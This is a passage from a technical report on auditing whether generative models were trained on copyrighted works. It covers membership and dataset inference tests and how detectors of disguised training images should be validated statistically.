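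An auditor could use the same method to search for a paraphrased novel or news article, but benchmark questions are easier to search for because they are short and the auditor has the full list. A book would first have to be cut into passages, each with its own search. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes a small trial of embedding search on part of a training corpus. The paper reports that the search was feasible but warns that this method makes it harder to separate texts that a model memorises from those that teach it general knowledge. Similarly, a search for a paraphrased news article will find other reporters' independent accounts of the same event.

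The experiments by Yang and colleagues also don't show that a paraphrase leads a model to reproduce the original wording. A model can answer a maths question correctly without having seen its exact text. A paraphrase mainly teaches a language model the content of the text, unlike a disguised image, which leads a generator to draw the protected picture itself.

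## Testing a trained model when its dataset is closed

When the training data are closed, an auditor has to test the trained model itself. The available tests rely on the fact that a model usually does slightly better on its training examples than on similar examples it wasn't trained on. The difference is usually too small to detect for a single picture, but it can provide evidence over a large collection.

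### Testing one image

Training a diffusion model reduces its error at predicting the noise in a latent, so the error should be lower for training images than for others. The simplest form of membership inference measures this directly:

1. Run the questioned image through the generator's encoder to get its latent.
2. Add random noise of a chosen strength, have the model predict the noise, and measure the squared error.
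3. Repeat with fresh noise and take the average.
4. Compare the average with the errors on images known to be outside the training set, and flag the questioned image if its error is unusually low.

The test works best with a fairly small amount of noise, because very little noise makes the task easy for any image and a lot makes it hard for any image.

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this test and three refinements on eight image generators, seven existing and one new, all trained on ImageNet or on COCO, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of images from outside the training set, guessing would also catch 1% of training images. Averaged over the eight models, the four tests caught between 1.0% and 2.2% of training images, and the best result for any test on any one model was 5.6%.

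### Why earlier results looked better

In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) traced the much higher success rates reported in earlier studies to two flaws in the experiments. Some studies used over-trained models, which had much lower errors on their small training datasets after hundreds of passes through them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on roughly 600 million images in a single pass. Other studies took the training images from one collection and the comparison images from another, so a test could succeed just by telling the two collections apart.

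Liang and You's CopyMark benchmark avoids both flaws as far as possible. It uses three generators trained for one pass over their data, with comparison images from the same source or a similar one. The table shows the AUC of three tests based on prediction error, first in two of the older setups and then in the three new ones.

| Generator | Training images / comparison images | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
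|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, over-trained | CelebA-HQ / FFHQ (two face collections) | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.917 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / COCO | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.587 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / COCO (slight mismatch) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.503 |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru / HakuBooru (comic art) | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.498 |

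The second and third rows are both for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and differ only in the comparison images. Replacing COCO with other LAION images reduced PIA's AUC from 0.762 to 0.535.

In the older setups, training images could be told apart from comparison images without using the generator. Liang and You showed this with a control experiment in which they trained an ordinary image classifier on the images alone. On new images from the two face collections, it caught 99% of the training images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, which was better than any of the membership tests. Because the classifier had no access to the generator, it must have detected differences between the collections rather than anything about training.

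The small remaining signal for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also uncertain. With 2,500 images on each side, chance moves the AUC by about 0.008, so it is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.535. But the classifier that did not use the generator also separated the two LAION samples slightly, flagging 46% of the training images and 39% of the others. Part of the signal may therefore come from a leftover difference between the samples.

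A second family of tests trains a classifier on the model's gradients for each image. These tests did better but were still unreliable. They made no errors on the images used to build them, but on new images in the three realistic setups they caught 55% to 89% of the images the model had trained on and wrongly flagged 11% to 43% of the others. The threshold was meant to limit false flags to 1%.

Liang and You suggest that the error-based tests fail because a single training pass over an image lowers the model's error on it only slightly, while the random noise in the test makes the measured error vary by more than that. They conclude that current membership tests are not reliable evidence that a developer used a particular image.

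### Pooling a collection

Many copyright owners have collections of works that a developer may have copied together. Dataset inference tests the whole collection at once, because a difference too small to detect in one image can become clear in an average over many.

Suppose training on an image lowers the model's error on it by a tenth of the standard deviation of errors across images. The error on a single image then barely distinguishes training images from others, with an AUC of about 0.53. If the auditor instead compares the average error on n suspect images with the average on n others, the difference between the averages varies by chance by only √(2/n) standard deviations. With 1,100 images on each side, that is about 0.043, so a difference of 0.1 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

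CDI, the method of Dubiński and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. The owner provides published works that the developer may have used, and a set of unpublished works of the same kind, which the developer can't have used.
2. A program takes several measurements of each image, including the older membership tests and three new ones. The most useful new one replaces the most important parts of the latent with noise and measures how well the model restores them.
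3. A simple classifier learns from some of the images to tell the published works from the unpublished ones, and then scores the rest. This rotates through five parts of the collection until every image has a score.
4. A statistical test checks whether the published works have higher scores on average. If a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, the auditor concludes that the developer used the collection.

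CDI worked with a suspect collection of as few as 70 images, on a text-to-image model trained on COCO's 80,000 images. It needed more for models trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million. For one that makes 512 by 512 pixel images, it needed 2,000, or 20,000 without the three new measurements. For some models, CDI also worked when the developer had used only a fifth of the suspect collection.

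Dubiński and colleagues also checked for false alarms by testing a suspect collection of images from outside the training set. The average p-value, the chance of seeing such a difference by luck, was about 0.4, far above the 0.01 maximum for a positive result. For training images it was a millionth or less.

This check used two random samples from the same test set, which is the ideal case. An artist's unpublished works may differ from the published ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using sketches as the unpublished set, but a classifier could easily learn to tell sketches from finished paintings. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) state in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* that such a mismatch produces false positives. An auditor could check for this by repeating the test on a model released before the artist published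 any of the works. A positive result on that model must come from differences between the images.

The other limitation is scale. CDI needed more images for its test as the training set grew and fewer as training went on longer. The models in its main experiments trained on at most 1.3 million images. In the earlier studies that Liang and You reviewed, generators trained on ImageNet made 300 to 500 passes through it. A single pass through hundreds of millions of images should leave a much weaker trace of each one. At an AUC of 0.505, the best result for Kohaku-XL, a pooled test based on that one measurement would need about 34,000 images on each side. Combining several measurements would reduce the number, but few individual artists have that many works.

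### Sound, and generators that work piece by piece

*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in generators of sound and music. Single-item tests were close to guessing on three of the four models, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.55. On the fourth, TANGO, which was trained on only 46,000 clips, the best test reached 0.71.

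Dataset inference succeeded on all four models. It needed 20 samples for TANGO, 300 each for FIGARO and AudioLDM2, and 900 for AudioGen. The samples for three of the models come mostly from a collection of ten-second clips, so 900 samples last about two and a half hours. Proboszcz and colleagues note that most of the models require more samples than an individual artist is likely to have, although a media company could provide them.

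Autoregressive image generators can reveal much more about their training data than diffusion models can. They turn a picture into a sequence of codes and learn to predict the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Kowalczuk and colleagues designed a membership test for these models that adds up evidence from every code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of images from outside the training set, the test identified 94.6% of the training images for the most vulnerable model, compared with 6.4% for similar tests on diffusion models. Their version of dataset inference needed as few as 4 images, against about 200 for diffusion models. They also extracted 698 training images from one large autoregressive model by giving it the start of each picture and letting it complete the rest.

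These models had also learned from ImageNet, so the results would probably be weaker for a generator trained on billions of images. Still, auditors should find out what kind of generator they are testing before deciding that a test won't work.

### Estimating how much of a collection was used

Most artists have no suitable set of unpublished works. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, replace it with synthetic pictures and estimate what share of a collection a developer used:

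1. An image generator makes a new version of each suspect picture, keeping its general content. The new pictures serve as the comparison set, since they can't have been in the training data.
2. An autoencoder encodes and decodes the original suspect pictures. This gives them the same small artifacts as the synthetic ones, so that the test doesn't simply detect which pictures a machine made.
3. A program takes membership measurements of both sets, using the model in question.
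4. A statistical method estimates what mixture of training images and other images would explain the measurements.

As a simplified example of the last step, suppose 30% of the comparison pictures score above some threshold, and 80% of training images would. If 45% of the suspect collection scores above it, the share of that collection used in training is (45 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 30%. In practice the 80% figure is unknown, and the method has to estimate it from the suspect collection itself.

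The synthetic pictures have to come from a different type of generator than the model under test. A diffusion model denoises pictures from another diffusion model unusually easily, which would distort the comparison. Łapacz and colleagues therefore used Stable Diffusion to test autoregressive models, and an autoregressive model to test a diffusion model.

The method was tested on four autoregressive generators and one diffusion generator, all trained on ImageNet. For most generators the average error was below 0.1, so a true share of 50% would typically be estimated at between 40% and 60%. Testing a collection of 1,000 images took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor. An earlier method had to train imitations of the tested model, and a single imitation would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

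However, the experiments did not include a developer who had used none of the collection. Łapacz and colleagues reason that dataset inference already shows whether a developer used any of it. But dataset inference requires unpublished works, which their method was meant to make unnecessary. Until someone tests their method on a model trained on none of the works, an estimate of 10% might mean that the developer used a tenth of them or none.

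### Training the model towards and away from a concept

D-Plus-Minus tests whether a model depends on a concept, such as a person's face, a building or a painter's work, instead of testing particular images. Man, Wei and Chen, in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, start from the idea that a work matters to a model if its outputs would change noticeably without that work. Retraining a large model without one work is impractical, so they make small changes to the finished model instead:

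1. Identify the concept in the questioned image and collect a few pictures of it. Their dataset has three to six per concept.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one to draw the concept better, and train the other in the opposite direction, so that it gets worse at it.
3. At several points during this training, generate pictures of the concept with each copy and with the original model. Use CLIP to measure how similar each copy's pictures are to the original's.
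4. Divide each similarity by the same copy's similarity on unrelated prompts, because further training changes everything a model draws.
5. Subtract the result for the second copy from the result for the first. A large difference suggests that the original model had learned the concept in training.

For example, suppose the first copy's pictures of a building have a similarity of 0.81 to the original's, the second copy's have 0.45, and both copies have 0.90 on unrelated prompts. Dividing by 0.90 gives corrected values of 0.90 and 0.50, a difference of 0.40. If the model had never learned the building, both corrected values might be near 0.70, and the difference would be close to zero.

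Man and colleagues tested the method on 429 concepts and four generators. They labelled each concept by whether it was in the training data and measured how well the score separated the two groups.

| AUC | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | SANA | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Architecture | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Paintings | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
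| Weighted average | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These averages are far better than the single-image results in CopyMark, but the question is easier. A model may have trained on thousands of photographs of a famous actor, and the test can show that it learned the face without showing that any particular photograph was in the data. A copyright owner with one painting usually needs to know whether that painting was in the data.

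The labels are another weakness. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, most of the concepts labelled as used come from a popular dataset known to be in the models' training data. But FLUX.1's developer has not published its training data, so for that model the labels are partly an assumption. The paper also reports no control like the one in CopyMark, in which a classifier tries to separate the two groups without the generator. If the concepts labelled as used are more famous or distinctive, the score may partly measure fame or distinctiveness. The method also scales the final score by the highest and lowest values among concepts of the same type, so an auditor with one painting would have to run the procedure on many others to interpret the result.

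*DCS* (Man, 2026) extends the approach to language models and to models that combine text and images. The two copies now each take one small training step, in opposite directions. DCS then measures the gap between their outputs on prompts about the work and subtracts the gap on unrelated prompts. For a language model, the gap is the difference between the probabilities the two copies give to each possible next word.

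DCS is mainly a theoretical paper. Its argument that the gap reflects the effect of removing a work assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks. Man checks the mathematics on a simple linear model fitted to medical data. The language-model example compares how confidently Qwen2.5-7B continues one copied passage and one control passage. This illustrates memorisation but does not test the two-copy method.

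The linear case also shows a problem, because the gap between the two copies there is proportional to the model's error on the work. Man notes that the gap disappears if the model reproduces the work perfectly. Models also usually make larger errors on works outside the training data, so in this simple setting the gap alone would tend to be larger for works the developer did not use. Man suggests testing a group of related examples instead of the exact work, as D-Plus-Minus does.

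Man also says that such a test can succeed only if the work is distinctive and the model's outputs reveal its influence. A developer who trains a model to suppress copied material may therefore hide the evidence. The test cannot detect a work whose removal would barely change the outputs, and the MIT experiments with removing single images suggest that this may be usual in a very large dataset.

### Paraphrased text

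Membership tests for language models work much like those for images. They check whether the model predicts a text unusually well. A developer can weaken them by training on a reworded version of the text, because the tests use the original wording.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured this effect. They had language models rewrite training texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. They trained a small open model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, further on either the originals or the rewritten texts, and ran nine membership tests using the originals. The tests detected training on the originals, but they performed much worse when the model had learned from the rewritten versions, even though it had kept the content. Some signal remained in certain forms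 of training.

The model in the experiment was trained on the texts three times, which made the tests more likely to succeed. Ertan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tests on a language model's original training are largely ineffective, even without paraphrasing, because the model is typically trained on each text only once. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to show that a developer used a copyrighted text.

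### How the tests should respond to disguised images

Disguised images should have the opposite effect to paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change what the model trains on. A disguised image looks different to a person but has nearly the same latent as the protected work. Lu and colleagues designed these images as replacements that leave the collection of latents almost unchanged. The membership tests for latent diffusion models also work on latents, so a model trained on a disguised image should have a lower error on the protected work itself, even though the work was never in the dataset.

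The test also adds noise, which should hide much of the small difference between the two latents. Suppose they differ by 0.05 at each position and the noise has a typical strength of 0.3. Their noisy versions are then nearly indistinguishable, so lowering the model's error on one should lower it on the other.

No known published experiment has run a membership test on a model trained on disguised images, so any claim about how the test would perform is an inference. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' experiments, in which generators trained on disguised images generated the hidden pictures. This shows that the content got into the model, but not that a membership test would detect it.

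If the inference is right, the copyright owner can test the work as usual, without finding the disguised image or even suspecting that it exists. This would also close a loophole described earlier, in which a developer truthfully answers that the work is not in the dataset because the dataset contains only a disguised copy.

A positive result can't show whether the model trained on a disguised copy or an open one, because both have nearly the same latent. It also can't identify the disguised image, which would score about the same as the work. The owner of the visible picture should get a negative result. If someone hid a painting in a photograph of a bottle, the original photograph would have a different latent, so the model would not have learned it, even though anyone looking through the dataset would think it was there.

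The signal could be weak because the disguised image's latent only approximates that of the copyrighted work, and because a few disguised images in a huge dataset would leave as faint a trace as a few undisguised copies. A mismatched caption may weaken it further. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes work showing that text-to-image models memorise the link between an image and its caption more strongly than the image alone. Newer membership tests use this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the caption. A disguised painting may have had the caption "a water bottle", so a test that uses the painting's title could miss it. It would help to run a test without a caption too.

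The pooled tests should behave in the same way if someone has disguised a whole collection. D-Plus-Minus should also respond if the model learned the concept from the disguised images, and it doesn't need the original caption. For autoregressive generators, the prediction depends on how the encoder turns latents into codes. If two latents are close enough to produce the same codes, the disguised image and the work are the same training example. But a small difference can also change a code, and the published disguised images were not designed for such encoders.

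None of this helps with ordinary alterations. A cropped or mirrored copy has a quite different latent from the original, so a test on the original may miss it, for much the same reason that text tests miss a paraphrase. An auditor can partly compensate by also testing mirrored versions and a few likely crops.

### What each method needs

Searching the dataset is the only method here that can check a single work directly and identify the image responsible. The tests on the model don't need the dataset, but each has its own requirements.

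| Method | Access to the model or data | What the owner must provide | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset search by latent | The training images and the encoder | One work | An image in the dataset has nearly the same latent |
| Membership inference | The model's noise predictions, or its weights for gradient tests | One work, plus similar images from outside the training data | The model probably trained on this work, but the test is unreliable for large models |
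| CDI | Noise predictions, or weights for the full version | From 70 to thousands of published works, and as many unpublished ones | The model trained on at least part of the collection |
| Method of Łapacz and colleagues | The model's predictions and a generator of another type | A collection, 1,000 images in one test | An estimate of the share used |
| D-Plus-Minus | The weights, to train two copies | A few pictures of the concept, plus other concepts for comparison | The model depends on the concept |

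Most of these tests cannot be run on commercial generators, because they need more than the finished pictures those services usually return. *Responsible Diffusion* mentions one membership test that needs only a service for making variations of an uploaded image. The other tests require the developer's cooperation or a court order. Dubiński and colleagues designed CDI for a trusted third party who would access the model for the owner. CDI needed about a third more images on average when it had the model's noise predictions but not its weights.

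The need for a collection is harder to get around. A stock photography company can provide thousands of pictures and probably some unpublished ones. An artist with one well-known painting has neither, and would learn little from any of these tests on a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

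## Measuring how often the detectors are wrong

A search of a training set flags images that may hide copyrighted content. To use the results, an auditor needs to know how many of the flagged images are probably clean and how many disguised images the search missed. The auditor can't count either in the training set, because nobody knows which of its images hide something. A tester can estimate both numbers by planting disguised images in a clean collection, then counting how many the detector finds and how many clean images it flags.

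*Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) describes a small test of this kind for a tool that finds repeated brain scans. The testers made 300 copies that kept the content of the original scan and 100 versions with the value of a single point changed. The tool matched all 300 copies to their originals and none of the 100 altered versions. The task was easy because that stage of the tool looks only for exact matches. But the test measured both missed copies and false matches, and the altered versions were as close to real copies as possible.

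A detector for disguised images also needs a threshold. The tester should choose it using one part of the planted and clean images and then apply it unchanged to the rest, because a threshold looks better on the images used to choose it. The classifiers that Liang and You tested in their CopyMark benchmark, for example, did far worse on new images than on those used to build them.

### What the published tests can support

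Lu and colleagues tested their detectors on only ten disguised images and did not keep any of them back for a separate test.

This matters most for the reference-free test, because its threshold for each kind of content was the lowest reconstruction error among the disguised images of that kind. The test was therefore certain to detect those images, but it could miss new ones. If someone made a fourth disguised *Sunflowers* in the same way, each of the four would be equally likely to have the lowest error, so there is a one in four chance that the new image would fall below the threshold and be missed. For the letter, which had four images, the chance is one in five. The expected detection rate on new images is 75% to 80%, even if they closely resemble the old ones.

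Luck could also explain some of the results. In the *Sunflowers* test, the three disguised images all had higher errors than the three base images. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six images have the highest errors, so this would happen one time in 20 even if disguising an image had no effect. The letter test had four images of each type and an AUC of 0.875. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 6% of the time.

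The comparison with 100 random photographs is stronger evidence. The three images hiding the *Starry Night* style had higher errors than all 100 photographs, which would happen by chance about once in 177,000 tries. Images that hide a whole picture or style therefore seem to have unusually high errors, but the test is far too small to show how often the detector would be wrong in a real audit.

The ten images are also less varied than their number suggests, since four of them hide the same letter behind photographs of water bottles. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared tools that trace a picture back to its registered original. They made many altered copies of each original, but treated each original as one observation because its copies tended to succeed or fail together. By the same reasoning, the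 four letter images are closer to one observation than to four.

### What no false alarms in 100 photographs means

The latent search flagged none of the 100 photographs, but its false positive rate could still be up to about 3%. A detector with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 innocent images (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the 3% limit holds with 95% confidence.

By the same calculation, a detector that makes no errors on n innocent images probably has a true error rate below 3/n. Kazempourradi and colleagues use a slightly stricter standard, under which a tester needs 3,688 independent items without an error to show a rate below one in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

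Ten protected pictures and 100 photographs make 1,000 pairs. Finding no false alarms among them would put the false-alarm rate below 0.3% only if the pairs were independent. They aren't, because they all use the same 100 photographs, and a photograph with an unremarkable latent will be far from all ten protected pictures.

### From an error rate to a number of suspects

Suppose an auditor searches MONET, the collection of 103,816,750 images that Aubin and colleagues assembled, for disguised copies of one painting. If there are 100 copies and the detector finds 90, the auditor's list contains those 90 and all the images that the detector wrongly flags.

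If the false positive rate is 3%, the highest plausible rate given the published test, the list contains about 3.1 million wrongly flagged images, and only about one in 35,000 flagged images is a true positive. Checking each one for ten seconds would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The true rate may be far lower, and probably is with a strict threshold, but a test on 100 photographs is too small to confirm that.

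The table gives the same calculation for lower rates. The second column is the number of clean images a tester has to check without an error to show that the rate is that low.

| False positive rate | Clean images needed | False suspects in MONET | Share of suspects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 3.1 million | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 104,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 104 | 46% |
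| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 | 99% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, more than half of the suspects are innocent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean images if the detector raises no false alarms, and about 4.7 million if it raises one.

These figures are for a single work, and each additional work gives every innocent image another chance to match. A photo agency that searches for 1,000 works at a false-positive rate of one in 10 million should expect about 10,400 false suspects. Kazempourradi and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that a service with millions of registered pictures needs a rate of one in 10 million or lower for each comparison.

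Ranking all the images by distance and checking only the closest runs into the same problem, even though it avoids choosing a threshold. If one innocent image in 100 million is closer to the painting than a particular disguised image is, the disguised image has only about a 35% chance of ranking first among MONET's images.

### How a second step changes the count

The second step of Lu and colleagues' test decodes each suspect, which should remove some of the false ones. Multiplying the error rates of the two steps is a valid way to estimate how many this removes only if the steps' errors are independent.

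For example, suppose the latent search wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000, or about 10,400 images in MONET. Suppose a tester also decodes a random sample of innocent images and finds that one in 100 decoded pictures resembles the painting closely enough to pass the second step. Multiplying the two rates gives one false suspect per million innocent images, or about 104 in MONET.

But the search chose the 10,400 images that reach the second step because their latents are close to the painting's. The decoder works from the same latents, so these images are much more likely than random ones to produce decoded pictures that resemble the painting. If half of them do, 5,200 false suspects remain, 50 times the estimate. The correct calculation multiplies the first step's error rate by the second step's error rate among images the first step flagged. A tester has to measure that second rate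 directly, by decoding innocent images that the search flagged.

A second step may not help even when it uses different information from the first. Kazempourradi and colleagues added a check that looks for matching details in two images and tests whether they line up, but saw no improvement in detection at the same overall false-match rate. Most of the false matches in their benchmark came from near-copies in a product catalogue, which probably pass both steps because their details do line up.

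The reconstruction error might be a more useful addition to the latent search, because it also depends on the suspect image's own pixels. The decoder should reproduce an innocent image that resembles the work almost unchanged, but it turns a disguised image into a different picture. An auditor could rank suspects highest when their latents are close to the work's and their reconstruction errors are large. This would work poorly for small hidden symbols such as the letter A, which barely raise the error, and no one is known to have tested the combination.

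### Why AUC says little here

The AUC summarises a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that no auditor would use on a large dataset. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the strict thresholds an audit needs.

Suppose one detector scores 90% of disguised images above every innocent image, and gives the other 10% scores no better than random. A second detector gives every disguised image a score drawn at random from the top tenth of innocent images' scores. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the auditor sets the threshold to flag one innocent image in a million, the first detector finds 90% of the disguised images, while the second finds one in 100,000.

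In the published results for the *Sunflowers* paintings, the reference-free test had an AUC of 0.9933 but flagged 2 of the 100 photographs. At that rate, it would flag about 2.1 million images in a collection the size of MONET.

A more useful figure is the detection rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, which Kazempourradi and colleagues report. At one false match in 10 million comparisons, the best copy detector found 75.5% of altered images, and DINOv2, the best method with a licence that allows commercial use, found 65.0%. The altered images were ordinary visible copies, so these figures don't apply to disguised images. CopyMark reports detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, which are reasonable for testing whether a model trained on a given image but far too high for searching a whole dataset.

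The other figure an auditor needs is precision, the share of flagged images that are real. If the detector finds a share d of the P disguised images and wrongly flags a share f of the N innocent ones, then

precision = dP / (dP + fN).

Precision depends on P, which the auditor doesn't know, so a tester should report it for several values of P. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of one in a million has a precision on MONET of about 1% if the collection contains one disguised image, 46% if it contains 100, and 99% if it contains 10,000. Precision measured on a test set in which a tenth of the images are disguised is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in an audit.

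### Choosing a clean collection

A proper validation starts with a large collection that contains no copies of the test works, which is hard to arrange. Kazempourradi and colleagues used product photographs from Amazon listings and set aside 2,000 images as innocent queries. Because sellers reuse photographs across listings, they then applied a rule fixed in advance and removed 486 of the queries, along with 6,015 of the 100,000 other background images. Without this check, the benchmark would have counted many correct matches as errors.

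An easier way to get innocent cases is to use works that are newer than the collection. MONET was released in May 2026, so it cannot contain a hidden copy of a picture first drawn after that. Any match must be a false alarm, unless the new picture copies an older one. For the SANA encoder, a tester could compare 1,000 new pictures with MONET's published latents without encoding the collection again. This would also show how much the false positive rate varies between works.

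For any other encoder, the tester has to encode the images first. Encoding 3 million images would take roughly 100 to 150 GPU hours at the rate Aubin and colleagues computed MONET's descriptors and latents. The tester should choose the images at random from the collection, since the first 3 million files may all come from a few websites.

A sample can also help predict results on the full collection. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, studied searches for a particular object among 100 million unrelated images. Results from a smaller collection are too optimistic because it lacks most of the rare images that cause the most trouble. Meivar and Avidan therefore took a random 5% of the images, fitted a standard curve to the highest similarity scores, and extended the curve to estimate how many of the unseen images would score even higher. Engineers use the same method to estimate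 the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

For one of the five networks tested, the true accuracy score at 100 million images was 0.266. Testing on the 5% sample alone gave 0.374, while the fitted curve predicted 0.260. The curve's average error over the five networks was 0.005. The method became much less accurate with fewer than about 50,000 sampled images, and Lu and colleagues tested only 100 photographs.

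Meivar and Avidan worked with descriptors from recognition networks, not autoencoder latents, and their scores are averages over more than 1,000 searches, so the prediction for any single work could be much further off. A tester could use their method to choose a threshold, but should confirm the false positive rate by counting real errors.

### Planting the disguised images

A tester can measure the detection rate more precisely with more planted images. If a detector finds all 10 planted images, the true rate could still be as low as 74%. If it finds 270 of 300, the true rate is probably between 86% and 93%. The 300 images should hide many different works, for the reason given by Kazempourradi and colleagues. If the tester uses some of the images to set the threshold and the rest to test the detector, all the images that hide the same work should go in the same group.

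The planted images should hide different works, and some should look nothing like the work they hide, unlike most of Lu and colleagues' images. Their latents should also vary in distance from the hidden work's latent. Training a small model on each image would show which ones still teach the model the hidden work. It would also show how far apart the latents can be before the image becomes harmless, which the published thresholds don't establish. Missing a harmless image shouldn't count against a detector.

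If one person makes all the planted images, the results may mostly reflect that person's habits. For the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, 11 editors altered pictures by hand, all with instructions to make the copies very hard to match. Papakipos and colleagues found that one editor's copies were much harder to recognise than another's, because the first editor often placed the original on top of another picture.

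The challenge is also a good example of how to keep the final test separate. For the last phase, the organisers released new queries that included kinds of alteration participants had not seen. A test for disguised images could similarly withhold one method of making them until the detector is final.

Finally, the tester should repeat everything for several encoders, building new disguised images for each one. Reasonable choices are the original Stable Diffusion encoder, one that keeps more numbers in its latent, such as FLUX.1's, a deep-compression encoder such as SANA's, and a recognition network such as DINOv2. Repeating part of the test on another type of computer would also be worthwhile. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that two kinds of processor converted the colours of the same video files slightly differently, which changed some of the watermark bits their software read. A disguised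 image depends on fine pixel patterns, so the same problem might affect its latent.

### Adding innocent look-alikes

Random photographs are too easy a test of false alarms, because most of them look nothing like the protected work. The test also needs innocent images that the detector is likely to flag by mistake for a known reason.

| Innocent image | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Same template | A bar chart with the same layout and different data | The search matches the layout |
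| Same scene | Another tourist's photograph of the same building | The search flags it, and the decoded picture also resembles the work |
| Same style | Another swirling night sky by the same painter | A judge mistakes the style for the work |
| Same background | The photograph of a bottle without the hidden letter | A loose threshold ignores the small difference |
| Protected by its artist | An unrelated drawing altered with Glaze or Nightshade | The reconstruction error is high, as it is for a disguised image |

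Testers can collect such images using methods from existing benchmarks. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026), a test of tools that detect plagiarised scientific figures, used an image search engine to find the eight closest results for each figure and discarded the first, which was often the original itself. It then used manual checks to remove any that might reuse part of the figure, which left 10,184 innocent images. For a latent search, the tester should also look for the images with the closest latents, because these may not look similar to a person or a search engine.

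Kazempourradi and colleagues used 1,000 other photographs of products whose main photograph was in their registry. Of these, 54 turned out to be recoloured versions of the registered photograph, and the team reported them separately.

People can't easily find protected pictures by looking, so the tester should apply each protection tool to clean pictures and keep the originals for comparison.

Testers should report results separately for each kind of look-alike, because the overall false positive rate depends mostly on how many look-alikes they included. Separate results would also show whether one threshold can work for every kind of picture. *FineVision* (2025), a dataset for training models on images and text, removed duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.95, chosen after trying several values by hand. Charts with the same template but different numbers scored just above the threshold,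 while real duplicates of hand drawings scored just below it, so no single threshold would have been right for both.

### Using human judges

Lu and colleagues judged their own results, but the judges in a proper test shouldn't know what a decoded picture is supposed to contain. For each decoded picture, a judge could look at five works, the protected one and four others with similar colours and layout, and say which one, if any, the picture came from. A judge who always picks one at random will choose the protected work 20% of the time.

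The decoded pictures should come from both planted images and innocent images that passed the latent search. The innocent ones show how often the decoding step wrongly confirms a suspect. If judges match none of 300 decoded innocent images to the protected work, that error rate is probably below 1%. If they match 150, the decoding step removes only half of the false suspects.

Several judges should see each picture, but their agreement isn't independent evidence, because a blurry yellow picture may remind all of them of *Sunflowers*. The wrong answers therefore need to be plausible, and collecting more pictures is better than collecting more opinions about the same ones. The tester also shouldn't tell the judges how many pictures come from disguised images.

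### Testing against people who know the detector

Someone who wants to hide a work may know how the auditor searches for it. The last part of the test should therefore give a separate team full knowledge of the detector, including the encoder and the threshold, and ask that team to make images that pass. The only published attempt is Lu and colleagues' small trial, in which the altered images passed the decoding check, but the generator no longer learned the hidden letter from them. An image should count as a successful evasion only if it passes the detector and a model trained on it still reproduces the work.

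One round of testing isn't enough, because the developers will improve the detector afterwards. Testing the new version on the old images would repeat the mistake of scoring a threshold on the images used to set it, so each new version needs new images, preferably from a different team. The testers can publish the success rate and the effort it took without releasing the images or the method, either of which could help someone infringe copyright.

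Kazempourradi and colleagues did something similar for fingerprints, which are short codes that identify a picture. Their tests included attacks by someone who knows the fingerprinting network, attacks developed on one network and tried on another, and forgeries, in which an unrelated picture gets a fingerprint that matches a registered one. A latent search can't distinguish a forgery from a disguised image, so a match doesn't show whether someone wanted to hide the work or to make a dataset without it appear to contain it.

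### How close existing benchmarks come

Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark measures detector errors more thoroughly than any other known benchmark. It covers 35 fingerprinting methods for images, sound and video, and sets each method's threshold on half of the innocent queries before testing it on the other half. It reports a false-match rate only when there are enough innocent queries to measure it. But its copies are ordinary altered versions and partial edits, and it contains no images built to match a work's latent in a generator's encoder.

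The dataset that accompanies *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* is for testing trained models rather than searching datasets. The paper's main reported result is also an AUC.

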